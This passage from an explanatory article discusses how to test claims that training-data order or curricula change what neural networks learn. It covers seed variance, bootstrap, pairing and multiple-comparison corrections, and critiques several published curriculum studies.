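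Welch's t-test is a reasonable alternative when scores are bell-shaped. Unlike the ordinary t-test, it allows the curriculum to change the spread of scores as well as the mean. Colas and colleagues prefer it to the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed runs. In their data, the bootstrap gave false positives about 10% of the time with five runs per arm, instead of the intended 5%. They advise against using it with fewer than 20 runs.

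A significant result can still be wrong. In another of their examples, five runs of a program beat five other runs of the same program with p = 0.031.

Fisher's exact test can be used for claims about the share of runs that learn a rule. It holds the total number of successes fixed and calculates how often chance alone would split them between the arms at least this unevenly. Suppose all ten curriculum runs learn the grammatical rule, compared with six of ten random-order runs. The probability of this exact split is 210/4,845 ≈ 0.043, and adding the probability of the reverse split gives a two-sided p ≈ 0.087. With the same shares but twice as many runs, 20 of 20 against 12 of 20, p is about 0.003.

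To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 95% in the share of runs with a given outcome, Fisher's test needs roughly 27 runs per arm.

Bouthillier and colleagues propose another easily interpreted measure, the probability that a run of one method beats a run of the other. They recommend claiming an improvement only if this probability is significantly above 50% and could plausibly exceed 75%. Keeping both false positives and false negatives at 5% takes 29 runs per method. For normally distributed scores, 75% corresponds to a difference of about 0.95σ. They need more than 17 runs mainly because they accept a 5% chance of missing the effect instead of 20%.

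### Resampling seeds and test items together

All these tests treat each network's score as one number. But the score also depends on which items happen to be in the test, and a claim is usually meant to hold for other items of the same kind. The multi-bootstrap, which Sellam and colleagues published with their 25 versions of BERT, handles both kinds of uncertainty at once. Each repetition works as follows:

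- Draw 25 networks at random from the 25, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
- Draw a new set of test items in the same way, and use it for all the networks.
- Recalculate the difference between the two methods.

The one-sided p-value is the share of a thousand repetitions in which the difference has the wrong sign. If each pretrained network has several fine-tuning runs, the method first averages their results within each network, because these runs are not independent evidence about pretraining.

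Sellam and colleagues applied this to gender bias in models that identify whom a pronoun refers to. Their bias score is the correlation across 60 occupations between a model's preferences and the actual share of women and men in each job. They tried to reduce it by training on text with gendered pronouns randomly swapped. Existing networks trained further on this text had an average bias of 0.256, and 25 new networks pretrained on it averaged 0.192.

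| What the bootstrap resamples | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|
| Networks only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

Resampling only the networks shows that new seeds would probably give the same result for these 60 occupations, but the last row shows that the result might not hold for other occupations. A researcher can easily generate thousands of new items for a test built from a template, such as the question-formation test, and nearly all the remaining uncertainty then comes from the networks.

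The opposite mistake is to rely on a large test set and ignore the seeds. For medical-imaging comparisons with one network per method, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, add the seed variance of both methods to the variance from the test items:

variance of the difference = (part from test items) + δ_A² + δ_B².

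A larger test set shrinks only the first term. If δ is one percentage point for both methods, the difference has a standard deviation of at least 1.4 points. Even on an unlimited test set, one method would have to lead by about 2.3 points before the chance that it is actually worse fell below 5%. In their simulations, which include finite test sets, the lead had to be more than 3 points.

This may be too strict for large test sets, as Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge. Their value for δ comes from studies with at most 188 test cases. Some of the variation between seeds in those studies probably came from independent errors on individual cases, which a larger test set would average out.

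### When sharing initializations helps

The two arms can share their initial weights, so that each curriculum run has a random-order partner. If ρ is the correlation between partners' scores, and both arms have the same spread, the variance of the difference within a pair is

2σ²(1 − ρ).

With ρ = 0.5, pairing halves the number of runs needed. With ρ = 0 it has no effect, and with a negative ρ it makes the comparison less precise. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, expresses this effect as an effective sample size, with r paired runs equivalent to r/(1 − ρ) independent ones.

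Sharma found correlations of 0.68 to 0.99 in a simulated economy where a program learns tax policy with and without a basic income. In one comparison with 22 seeds, the basic income lowered a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. The 95% interval was 0.027 to 0.052 with pairing, but included zero without it. Sharma suggests that the seed largely determines which kind of tax policy the program settles on, and that adding a basic income only adjusts that policy.

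Pairing also helped Sellam and colleagues when they trained each of their 25 networks further on the text with swapped pronouns. The bias scores before and after this training overlapped considerably, but most individual networks improved, and the paired p-value was 0.001. Here, the two versions of each network shared all of their pretraining.

Paired runs in a data-order experiment can share only their initial weights, because the experiment changes the order. When researchers crossed initializations with data orders, scores from runs with the same initialization often had a correlation (ρ) near zero. Planning a smaller experiment in the hope of a high ρ would therefore be unwise.

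A curriculum experiment with five paired seeds shows the uses and limits of pairing. Hejabi, Dehghani and Piray (2026), in *Voltic*, trained small Transformers to recall the value belonging to each key when some values change partway through a sequence. One arm trained on this target task for 12,000 updates. The other spent the first 10,000 updates on an easier task, in which every key appears with its value only once, and the last 2,000 on the target task. The two runs in each pair had the same initial weights, and both arms processed the same number of tokens.

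In Hejabi and colleagues' paper, the five runs with the curriculum averaged 99.43% and the five without it averaged 21.05%. The reported uncertainties of 0.12 and 18.22 are standard errors of the mean, so multiplying them by √5 gives standard deviations of about 0.27 and 40.7. One run at 94% and four at 3% would produce about the same mean and standard deviation as the runs without the curriculum, and the paper reports that one of those runs succeeded and the other four failed.

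Pairing added almost no precision here because the curriculum runs hardly vary. Even a perfect correlation between paired runs would only reduce the standard deviation of the difference from 40.7 to 40.5 points. But with so few runs, pairing is still useful because it ensures that the curriculum arm did not simply get better initial weights.

The choice of test matters more. With five pairs, a paired permutation test has 2⁵ = 32 ways to swap the labels within pairs, so its p-value cannot be lower than 2/32 ≈ 0.063. The unpaired version gives 0.008, because every curriculum run beat every other run. Fisher's test on five successes against one gives 0.048. A researcher who chose among these tests after seeing the results could report whichever suited the argument. With so few pairs and little reason to expect partners' scores to be correlated, the unpaired permutation test is the better choice,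 although it can be too lenient if the correlation is negative.

The curriculum's effect is hardly in doubt. On two harder versions of the task, all the runs without the curriculum stayed near 3%, while the curriculum runs averaged 88% and 72%. But the two arms trained on different examples, so this is not purely an effect of order. Hejabi and colleagues also say that the experiment does not identify which learned computation produces the benefit.

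### Common errors

More runs don't fix a baseline that uses only one shuffle, and Bouthillier and colleagues give a formula for the general problem. Suppose k runs have some random choice in common, such as the shuffle, and this makes their scores correlate by ρ. If a single score has variance v, the average of the k scores has variance

v/k + ρv(k − 1)/k.

The first term shrinks as k grows, but the second approaches ρv. With ρ = 0.2, a hundred runs that share one shuffle give no better an estimate of the average result of random-order training than five runs that each use a different shuffle.

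Bouthillier and colleagues also measured how much variation each source of randomness causes, using 200 runs per source. The choice of training and test examples usually caused the most. Initialization and data order caused similar amounts, generally less than half as much. They then tested the common practice of averaging runs that differ only in initialization. Even in the task where this worked best, averaging any number of such runs was no more precise than averaging two runs in which everything varied, including the tuning of settings such as the learning rate. They recommend varying as many sources as possible. A claim about the order of one fixed set of examples requires new shuffles but not necessarily new training examples.

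Reporting only the best seed can also create a spurious effect. The best of five runs is on average 1.16σ above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54σ above. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained an image classifier with 10,000 seeds and got accuracies from 89.01% to 90.83%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. He notes that many computer-vision researchers would consider the 1.82-point gap between the worst and best seeds a publishable improvement.

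Picard argues that researchers search through seeds unknowingly, because every small change to a method also produces a new random run, and they keep the changes that seem to help. Someone who tries eight versions of a curriculum and compares the best with one set of shuffled runs has also searched through seeds. The remedy is to retrain the chosen version with new seeds and report only those runs.

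Removing outliers after seeing the results is harder to judge, because some runs do fail. The two-standard-deviation limit that van der Wal and colleagues used to find abnormal runs would be a risky rule for deleting them. Even if all ten scores in a group come from the same normal distribution, at least one falls outside the limits more than a fifth of the time. A safer rule uses a criterion other than the outcome, such as a training loss that never falls, and applies equally to both arms. If the curriculum prevents failures, deleting the failed baseline runs removes that effect from the comparison.

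The last error is to test many measures and report only the ones that change. With 30 independent measures and no real effect, the chance that at least one reaches p < 0.05 is 79%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method is less strict but still limits the chance of any false positive to the same 5%. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a paper on training language models with random rewards, applies Holm's method within seven families that contain 290 tests in total.

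Correcting for multiple measures increases the number of runs needed. With five runs per arm, the lowest possible permutation p-value is 0.008, which is low enough for a Bonferroni correction over six measures but not over seven. For the 30 subcategories of HANS, the threshold would be 0.0017, which takes at least seven runs per arm to reach. Naming one main measure in advance requires fewer runs.

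### What to do when runs are expensive

The obvious objection is the amount of compute required. Each of the 25 BERT pretraining runs took 4.5 days on 16 of Google's TPU chips, or 1,728 chip-hours. Seventeen runs in each of two arms would take nearly 59,000 chip-hours.

Published collections of pretrained networks can provide part of the evidence.

| Collection | Runs | What it can provide |
|---|---|---|
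| MultiBERTs (Sellam and colleagues) | 25, with intermediate checkpoints for five | Seed spread of BERT, and 25 starting points for fine-tuning |
| Stanford's GPT-2 models | 10 across two sizes, each with about 600 checkpoints | Spread during training as well as at the end |
| PolyPythias (van der Wal and colleagues) | 10 at each of five sizes, each with 154 checkpoints | Spread by model size, with the shuffled training data for every seed |
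| 7-billion-parameter models (Madaan and colleagues) | 10, not released | Published standard deviations only |

These collections are most useful for experiments on fine-tuning. A researcher can fine-tune each of the 25 BERTs once with a curriculum and once with a random order to test whether the effect depends on one particular pretrained network. The researcher doesn't have to pretrain the networks, but still has to do the random-order fine-tuning runs, because the collection doesn't include them.

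For a pretraining curriculum, the ten published runs of one size could replace most of the baseline. Three or four curriculum runs would then be enough to detect an effect of 2σ. This works only if everything except the order matches. Bouthillier and colleagues got different results from different graphics card models and different versions of the same software. Sellam and colleagues followed the original BERT's recipe closely, yet the original BERT scored higher than all 25 of their networks on one test and lower than all of them on another. A new study therefore needs at least one or two random-order runs of its own to check that its setup reproduces the published spread.

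Using small models also saves money. Picard's 10,000 runs took 30 seconds each, about 83 hours in total on one graphics card. With runs this short, a researcher can measure how often a curriculum changes the learned rule, include several control orders and repeat the whole study. Experiments on small models can establish that order has an effect and show which measures are too noisy to use in a larger experiment.

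Runs of smaller models can't be used to estimate σ for a larger model. In the question-formation experiments, three-layer networks formed a single group, while six-layer networks split into two. Both abnormal PolyPythias runs were at the largest size, and the 40 smaller runs showed no sign of the problem.

If a model is so large that only one curriculum run is possible, the prediction interval still applies as long as there are a few matching random-order runs. Without them, the curriculum run can show what this network learned, but not whether the data order caused it.

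## Published claims about data order held against the baseline

To check a published claim about data order, a reader needs to know how many random orders the baseline contains and how much the reported measure varies between them. Papers often leave out one or both.

### Easy images and growing training sets

In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained more than 25,000 image classifiers, partly to test whether showing easy images first helps. In their curricula, a score ranks the images by difficulty, and a pacing function sets how many of the easiest ones the network trains on at each stage. An anti-curriculum starts with the hardest images.

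An easy-first curriculum also starts with a small training set that grows. To separate the effect of the order from the effect of the growth, Wu and colleagues added a random curriculum, in which the set grows at the same pace but the images enter it in random order. If easy-first training beats ordinary training but not the random curriculum, the benefit probably comes from the growing set.

Wu and colleagues combined 180 pacing functions with each of the three orders and trained three seeds of every combination. Even if neither pacing nor order had any effect, the best of 180 three-run averages would typically be about 1.6σ above the mean. They therefore also trained 540 ordinary runs, divided them into 180 groups of three, and used the best group's average as the baseline, so that ordinary training had as many chances of a high score by luck as each kind of curriculum.

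On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, no curriculum was significantly better than this baseline, and the random curriculum did at least as well as the other two. But easy-first training helped on CIFAR-100 when it lasted only 1,760 or 352 steps instead of 35,200, or when some labels were wrong. It also beat the random curriculum in those cases, so the growing training set can't fully explain the benefit. However, easy images are in the set from the start, so the network trains on them more often than on hard ones, and under some pacing functions it never trains on the hardest. The benefit could therefore come from the mixture of examples rather than their order.

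These results concern accuracy, but Wu and colleagues also recorded the epoch from which each network classified a given image correctly through the end of training. Networks trained with an anti-curriculum learned hard images sooner but ended up about as accurate as the others. Data order therefore affected when the networks learned particular images, but whether the finished networks work differently remains open.

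### Grammar scores from a single shuffle

*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* avoids the problem of mixture because every order contains the same text sequences, each exactly once. It trains Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens, either in random order or sorted by one of three scores: the age at which people learn the words, the frequency of the words, or the variety of verbs. Its weakness is that the baseline is a single random shuffle. Only the 14M and 31M models have three seeds, which are used to analyse the phases of training.

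The main behavioural results come from BLiMP, a collection of 67 grammar tests with 1,000 sentence pairs each. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. The paper highlights an average gain of about 9 points on one kind of *wh*-question under the verb-variety curriculum, and an average loss of about 14 points on superlative quantifiers, such as *at least*, under the frequency curriculum. The table gives the differences from the random order at each size.

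| Curriculum and test | 14M | 31M | 70M | 160M | 410M | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb variety, *wh*-questions | +12.2 | +18.7 | +13.6 | +1.2 | −1.5 | +8.8 |
| Frequency, superlative quantifiers | −26.4 | −0.5 | −31.7 | −14.8 | +3.5 | −14.0 |
| Verb variety, superlative quantifiers | −30.5 | −15.7 | −4.0 | −17.7 | +1.0 | −13.4 |

The paper suggests that the frequency curriculum hurts quantifiers because it puts code and templated text early. But the verb-variety curriculum does almost as badly on the same test, and the age-of-learning curriculum loses 9 points on average. Since all three curricula score below the same random-order baseline, the baseline's score may be high by chance. Its score on the *wh*-questions may also be low by chance, as it is the lowest of the four at both 14M and 31M.

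If the five sizes count as five independent comparisons, the 95% interval runs from about −2 to +20 points for the gain (p ≈ 0.08) and from about −33 to +5 for the loss (p ≈ 0.11). With 67 tests and three curricula, there were 201 average differences to choose from, and chance alone would make about 16 of them look as strong as the gain. This calculation may understate the evidence for the gain on *wh*-questions. The three smallest models all gained at least 12 points, and if the benefit really disappears in larger models, part of the variation between sizes isn't noise.

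*Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of which BLiMP scores are stable. It compared pairs of models at successive checkpoints. The difference within a pair had an average standard deviation across checkpoints of 5.7 points on the semantic tests, which include the quantifiers, and 0.9 on the syntactic tests, which include the *wh*-questions. Those models were larger and the figures come from groups of tests, so the comparison is loose, but it makes the *wh*-question gain more believable than the quantifier loss.

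Scoring the ten PolyPythias runs at each of these five sizes on the same tests could answer the question. It would show, for example, how often a randomly ordered 14M model reaches 54.6% on *wh*-questions, the score achieved with the verb-variety curriculum. The PolyPythias seed also changed how documents were packed into sequences, so the spread between runs might be slightly too large to serve as the baseline.

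The paper makes more modest claims about the inside of the networks. A statistical model uses 14 measurements of the weights to assign each checkpoint of the 14M runs to one of five states. All four orders pass through the same states and differ mainly in how long they stay in each. Van der Wal and colleagues had already found consistent phases across random seeds, so the shared sequence is expected from the random-order baseline. The differences in time spent in each state could still be an effect of the curriculum, if they are larger between orders than between the three seeds of one order.

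The evidence is stronger for the output layer. Late in training under the random order, a few directions dominated this layer in models of up to 160M parameters, while the loss got worse. This didn't happen under the curricula. The contrast appeared at four model sizes, so it is hard to attribute to bad luck, although all four may have used the same shuffle. In a control run at 31M, reversing the verb-variety curriculum removed its accuracy advantage but still left the output layer much less concentrated than the random order did. Showing low-variety text first therefore can't be the only reason for the lower concentration.

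### Formal languages before natural ones

Some researchers train a language model briefly on an artificial language before natural text. A popular choice is k-Shuffle Dyck, made of interleaved pairs of brackets. Michael Hu and colleagues reported in 2025 that training on it first could reduce the training tokens needed by 33%, and attributed the benefit to a grammatical bias that carries over to natural language. Their claim is that what comes first in training affects what a network learns, though it isn't purely about order because the artificial text is extra data.

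Yamaguchi and colleagues tested training on brackets before natural text, using four mixtures of training text and three model sizes, from 500 million to 3 billion parameters. Each model trained for 500 steps on brackets and then 10,000 on natural text. One control skipped the first phase, and another used ordinary text for it. With the brackets, the average score on ten benchmarks was higher in 10 of the 12 combinations of mixture and size, unchanged in one and half a point lower in one.

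With the 3-billion-parameter model and Marin, a mixture of mostly web text, the average gain was 1.9 points with a standard deviation of 0.5. That deviation is across six checkpoints of one run with brackets and one without, not across seeds, so a lucky seed could raise the gain at all six. Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated this configuration with three seeds. The other configurations have one run per arm, so it matters that the gain recurs across them.

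The ordinary-text control also gives a rough measure of how far scores move when nothing important changes. On HellaSwag, the test of choosing sensible continuations, this control differed from plain training by at most 1.0 point in the 12 combinations, and typically by about 0.6. The bracket models gained in all 12, by 2.2 points on average and by more than 1.0 in nine. Madaan and colleagues also found a very small seed spread on this benchmark, so the gain is very unlikely to be seed variation.

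The effect on grammar differs. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained two pairs of 3-billion-parameter models for longer, one pair on Marin and the other on the web collection C4. The table shows the bracket model's score minus the plain model's, in points.

| Training text and measure | 21B tokens | 42B | 63B | 84B | 100B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4, ten benchmarks | +1.2 | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.8 | +1.6 |
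| C4, BLiMP | +3.0 | +3.1 | −2.2 | −0.7 | −15.5 |
| Marin, ten benchmarks | +1.1 | +1.6 | +1.5 | +1.3 | +1.2 |
| Marin, BLiMP | −3.1 | −10.3 | −1.2 | +1.3 | −0.6 |

The two C4 runs would have supported the claim that training on brackets improves grammar if they had been stopped at 42 billion tokens, but the opposite claim at 100 billion. In the main experiment, using the last checkpoint instead of the average over six reversed the sign of the BLiMP effect in half of the 12 combinations, but never reversed the sign of the effect on the benchmark average. The grammar results in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* come from final checkpoints, which is another reason to be cautious about them.

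Yamaguchi and colleagues propose that training on brackets teaches models to look up information from earlier in the text. In all 12 combinations, models trained on brackets got better at repeating a list of nouns, and the benefits were largest on benchmarks that depend on the preceding passage. Two other artificial tasks that require looking up a particular earlier position also helped. A task that only requires remembering which symbols have appeared lowered scores by 7.2 points on average. These results fit the explanation well, but they come from comparing a handful of tasks rather than from intervening on the networks' internal computation.

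In a second study, *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) found much less consistent gains and pointed out that the 33% saving came from one run. They trained models on six European languages with four bracket languages, two tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) and three seeds per setup. For their smallest models, they report whether all three seeds gained, all three lost, or the seeds disagreed. If each seed were equally likely to gain or lose, all three would gain in an eighth of the setups.

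| 24 setups per tokenizer | All three gain | Seeds disagree | All three lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from coin tosses | 3 | 18 | 3 |
| Llama tokenizer | 15 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemma tokenizer | 5 | 14 | 5 |

The results with the Gemma tokenizer look much like coin tosses, but with the Llama tokenizer, one bracket language produced a gain in all 18 runs across the six languages. If the runs were independent, the probability of this happening by chance would be 1 in 262,144, or about 1 in 33,000 after allowing for the eight combinations of bracket language and tokenizer. The runs are probably not fully independent, since Riazhskykh and colleagues used the same three seed numbers throughout.

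They also measured how many tokens earlier the bracket model reaches the ordinary model's loss. This measure is sensitive because loss falls slowly late in training, so a tiny difference in loss between two seeds can look like a large reduction in tokens. Their models were trained on only 655 million tokens each, compared with 21 billion in the main experiment of Yamaguchi and colleagues. The two studies are compatible, and together they suggest that the benefit is real in some settings and that one run in a new setting can easily mislead.

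### Small gains in perplexity

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Data Teach?*, designed a curriculum around the mechanism a model uses to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in a text. The model has to link each token to the one before it, find the earlier match, and copy what came next. They selected examples that most affected the matching step while it was forming and moved them to the beginning of training.

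They tested order separately on a 160-million-parameter model by arranging the same selected examples in three orders. The results are in perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

| Order of the same examples | All text | Mathematics | Code | Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linking and matching together, then matching | 7.669 | 18.383 | 4.043 | 41.42 |
| Mixed | 7.687 | 18.427 | 4.056 | 41.37 |
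| Matching first | 7.702 | 18.424 | 4.070 | 41.28 |

Each order has only one run. The intended order's loss is 0.0024 lower than the mixed order's and 0.0043 lower than the reverse order's. When Kim and colleagues changed only the data order of a 300-million-parameter model, the standard deviation of the loss was 0.0072. Their model trained on far fewer tokens, so the standard deviation here may be smaller. But it would have to be below about 0.0009 for single runs to establish the first gap, and below about 0.0015 for the second. On web text, the ranking of the three orders is reversed. These three runs therefore provide almost no evidence that the order matters.

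The comparison between the full curriculum and ordinary training is better supported. Chen and colleagues repeated it from three initializations, training on 3 billion tokens each time, and the curriculum lowered perplexity by 1.26%, 1.58% and 1.00%. The average is 1.28%, with a 95% interval from about 0.6% to 2.0%, which is good evidence that the curriculum beats the ordinary order it was compared with. If all three pairs used the same ordinary order, some of the gain could be because that order was a poor one. That is unlikely to explain all of the gain, which is about 0.013 in loss, nearly twice the standard deviation that Kim and colleagues found for changes in order.

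The evidence about the mechanism is weaker than the evidence about perplexity. Chen and colleagues also measured the loss on natural passages where the model has to recall an earlier pairing, which is closer to what the curriculum was meant to teach. With the curriculum, this loss improved for two of the initializations and got slightly worse for the third. Matching developed earlier in the model's attention heads with the curriculum, but when Chen and colleagues followed a fixed set of heads, the advantage had disappeared by the end of training. The curriculum may therefore have affected when the mechanism formed more than it affected what the finished network does.

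The longest experiment trained one network with the curriculum and one without. After 100 billion tokens, their perplexities were 12.503 and 12.558. Between 75 and 100 billion tokens, the published gaps range only from 0.054 to 0.056, and the network trained with the curriculum does better on all six kinds of text. That network is reliably better than the other, but these results don't show that the curriculum would win again if both were retrained, because all the measurements come from the same two runs.

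Chen and colleagues also note that the curriculum run passed the ordinary run's final score after 82 billion tokens, a saving of nearly a fifth. The final difference in loss is only 0.0044. Expressing small differences as tokens saved makes them look large, as it did in the experiments with brackets.

### A seed sweep used the wrong way

Chan (2026), in *Statistical Properties of the King Wen Sequence*, did measure the seed spread, with 30 runs. The King Wen sequence is the traditional order of the 64 hexagrams in the *I Ching*, an ancient Chinese book of divination. Neighbouring hexagrams differ more than they would in a typical random order, and Chan tested whether this pattern could improve the training of a small language model. He found that it didn't, but the way he used the seed spread doesn't fully support his reasoning.

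In one experiment, the learning rate rose and fell according to the sequence. This doesn't change the data order, but it shows how Chan used the sweep. Scores are in bits per byte, a form of loss. The 30 ordinary runs had a mean of 1.756, a standard deviation of 0.009 and a range from 1.732 to 1.773. The 95% prediction interval for one more ordinary run is therefore

1.756 ± 2.045 × 0.009 × √(1 + 1/30) ≈ 1.737 to 1.775.

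| Learning-rate pattern | Score | Change reported by Chan |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.731 | −0.023 |
| Shao Yong, another hexagram order | 1.732 | −0.021 |
| King Wen, weak | 1.777 | +0.024 |
| King Wen, medium | 1.785 | +0.032 |
| King Wen, strong | 1.790 | +0.036 |

Chan uses different tests for improvement and harm. He dismisses the two improvements because they are smaller than 0.041, the width of the seed range, but accepts the harm from the King Wen pattern because those scores are above the highest seed's. None of the five changes would count under the first test, since all are smaller than 0.041. If a score only had to fall outside the seed range, the random pattern would count too, because its score of 1.731 is below the lowest seed's.

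The width of the range is a poor threshold. It measures the gap between the best and worst runs, but a new run should be compared with the whole distribution. Ranges also widen as runs are added, so a larger sweep would make every effect harder to detect.

All five scores lie outside the prediction interval. But Chan tested five patterns, and a Bonferroni correction widens the interval to about 1.731–1.781. The random pattern is then at the edge, the Shao Yong and weak King Wen patterns fall inside, and the medium and strong King Wen patterns remain outside. So Chan is probably right about the harm, at least at the higher strengths. The improvements are borderline. Chan used only seed 42 for all five patterns, so retraining with each pattern on several new seeds would be more informative than debating the threshold.

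The spread from the sweep may not apply to Chan's experiment on data order, which collected small batches in groups of 64 and rearranged them by difficulty. The experiment's ordinary run scored 1.719, about four standard deviations below the sweep's mean and better than all 30 of its runs. Something besides the seed must have differed. One possibility is speed, because every run lasted five minutes rather than a fixed number of updates.

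In the ordering experiment, where lower scores are better, random shuffling of the batches scored 1.614, easy-to-hard 1.632 and King Wen 1.662. Easy-to-hard looks like an improvement of 0.087 over the ordinary run, but it scored 0.018 worse than random shuffling. Collecting the batches and leaving them in their original order also improved the score, to 1.680, which can't be an effect of ordering by difficulty.

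Chan then repeated the experiment on an Apple computer with different software, where the benefit of random shuffling shrank from 0.106 to 0.019. The seed spread was also larger there, with a reported noise level of ±0.060 from only three seeds, and no order differed from the ordinary one by more than that. Chan suspects that the original gains came from the software used to speed up training on the Nvidia card. The difficulty score also changed between the two experiments, but random shuffling doesn't use that score, so the change can't explain why its benefit nearly vanished. These experiments don't show that any designed order is better than random shuffling.

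### A frequency predicted from the order

The clearest effect on a network's internal computation comes from LeDoux's study of addition modulo 9,973. The designed order sorts the examples by the remainder when the first number is divided by 99, so that the first numbers run 0, 99, 198 and so on. Networks can solve this task by representing numbers as waves that each complete a whole number of cycles between 0 and 9,973. A wave that repeats every 99 numbers would complete about 100.7 cycles (9,973/99), so LeDoux predicts that the network will build its solution around a wave with 101 cycles, the nearest whole number.

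Frequency 101 was the strongest in all six seeds that LeDoux tried with the designed order. Each seed also selected a different set of training examples, so the result doesn't depend on one sample. If all of the about 4,986 possible frequencies were equally likely, 101 would have a 0.02% chance of being the strongest in any one run, and six such runs by coincidence would be virtually impossible. With the same initialization and examples but a repeated random order, the strongest frequency early in training was 2,205.

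A few runs are enough here because the theory predicts one of thousands of possible outcomes. Changing the order would test the formula further. If 50 replaces 99, for example, the strongest frequency should be 199.

The better-known result, 99.5% accuracy against 0.30%, has a thinner baseline.

| Order | Seeds | Runs that generalized |
|---|---|---|
| Designed, repeated every epoch | 6 | 5 |
| Random, repeated every epoch | 6 | 6 |
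| New shuffle every epoch | 1 | 0 |

The advantage can come only from repetition, and just one run tested fresh shuffling. Comparing its failure with the 11 successes in 12 runs gives a one-sided p-value of 2/13 ≈ 0.15. LeDoux argues that more seeds were unnecessary because earlier work had shown that ordinary shuffling leads networks to memorize such data long before they generalize. This is reasonable, and the failed run had 5,000 epochs, compared with 700 for the runs in the seed test. Still, measuring how often fresh shuffling fails with a few more seeds would take little compute, since LeDoux estimates that the main results take less than 36 hours to reproduce on one graphics card.

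In the designed-order run that failed, the strongest frequency was also 101, but accuracy stalled at 20–25%. The order determined which frequency the network started with, but did not ensure that it would complete the solution. The networks trained with designed and random repeated orders seem to use the same kind of algorithm with different frequencies. Whether that difference counts as a different mechanism depends on how finely one distinguishes mechanisms.

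LeDoux suggests that Wu and colleagues found so little benefit from curricula because they reshuffled the images within each stage, which would cancel the effect of any consistent order. No one has tested this on their image classifiers. In a smaller version of the addition task, where the training set covered about a quarter of all possible examples, fresh shuffling worked too, and repeating an order made learning only about 20% faster in a single seed. The effect may therefore be large only when data are scarce. Language-model pretraining usually goes through the text only once, so no order is repeated and the effect can't arise.
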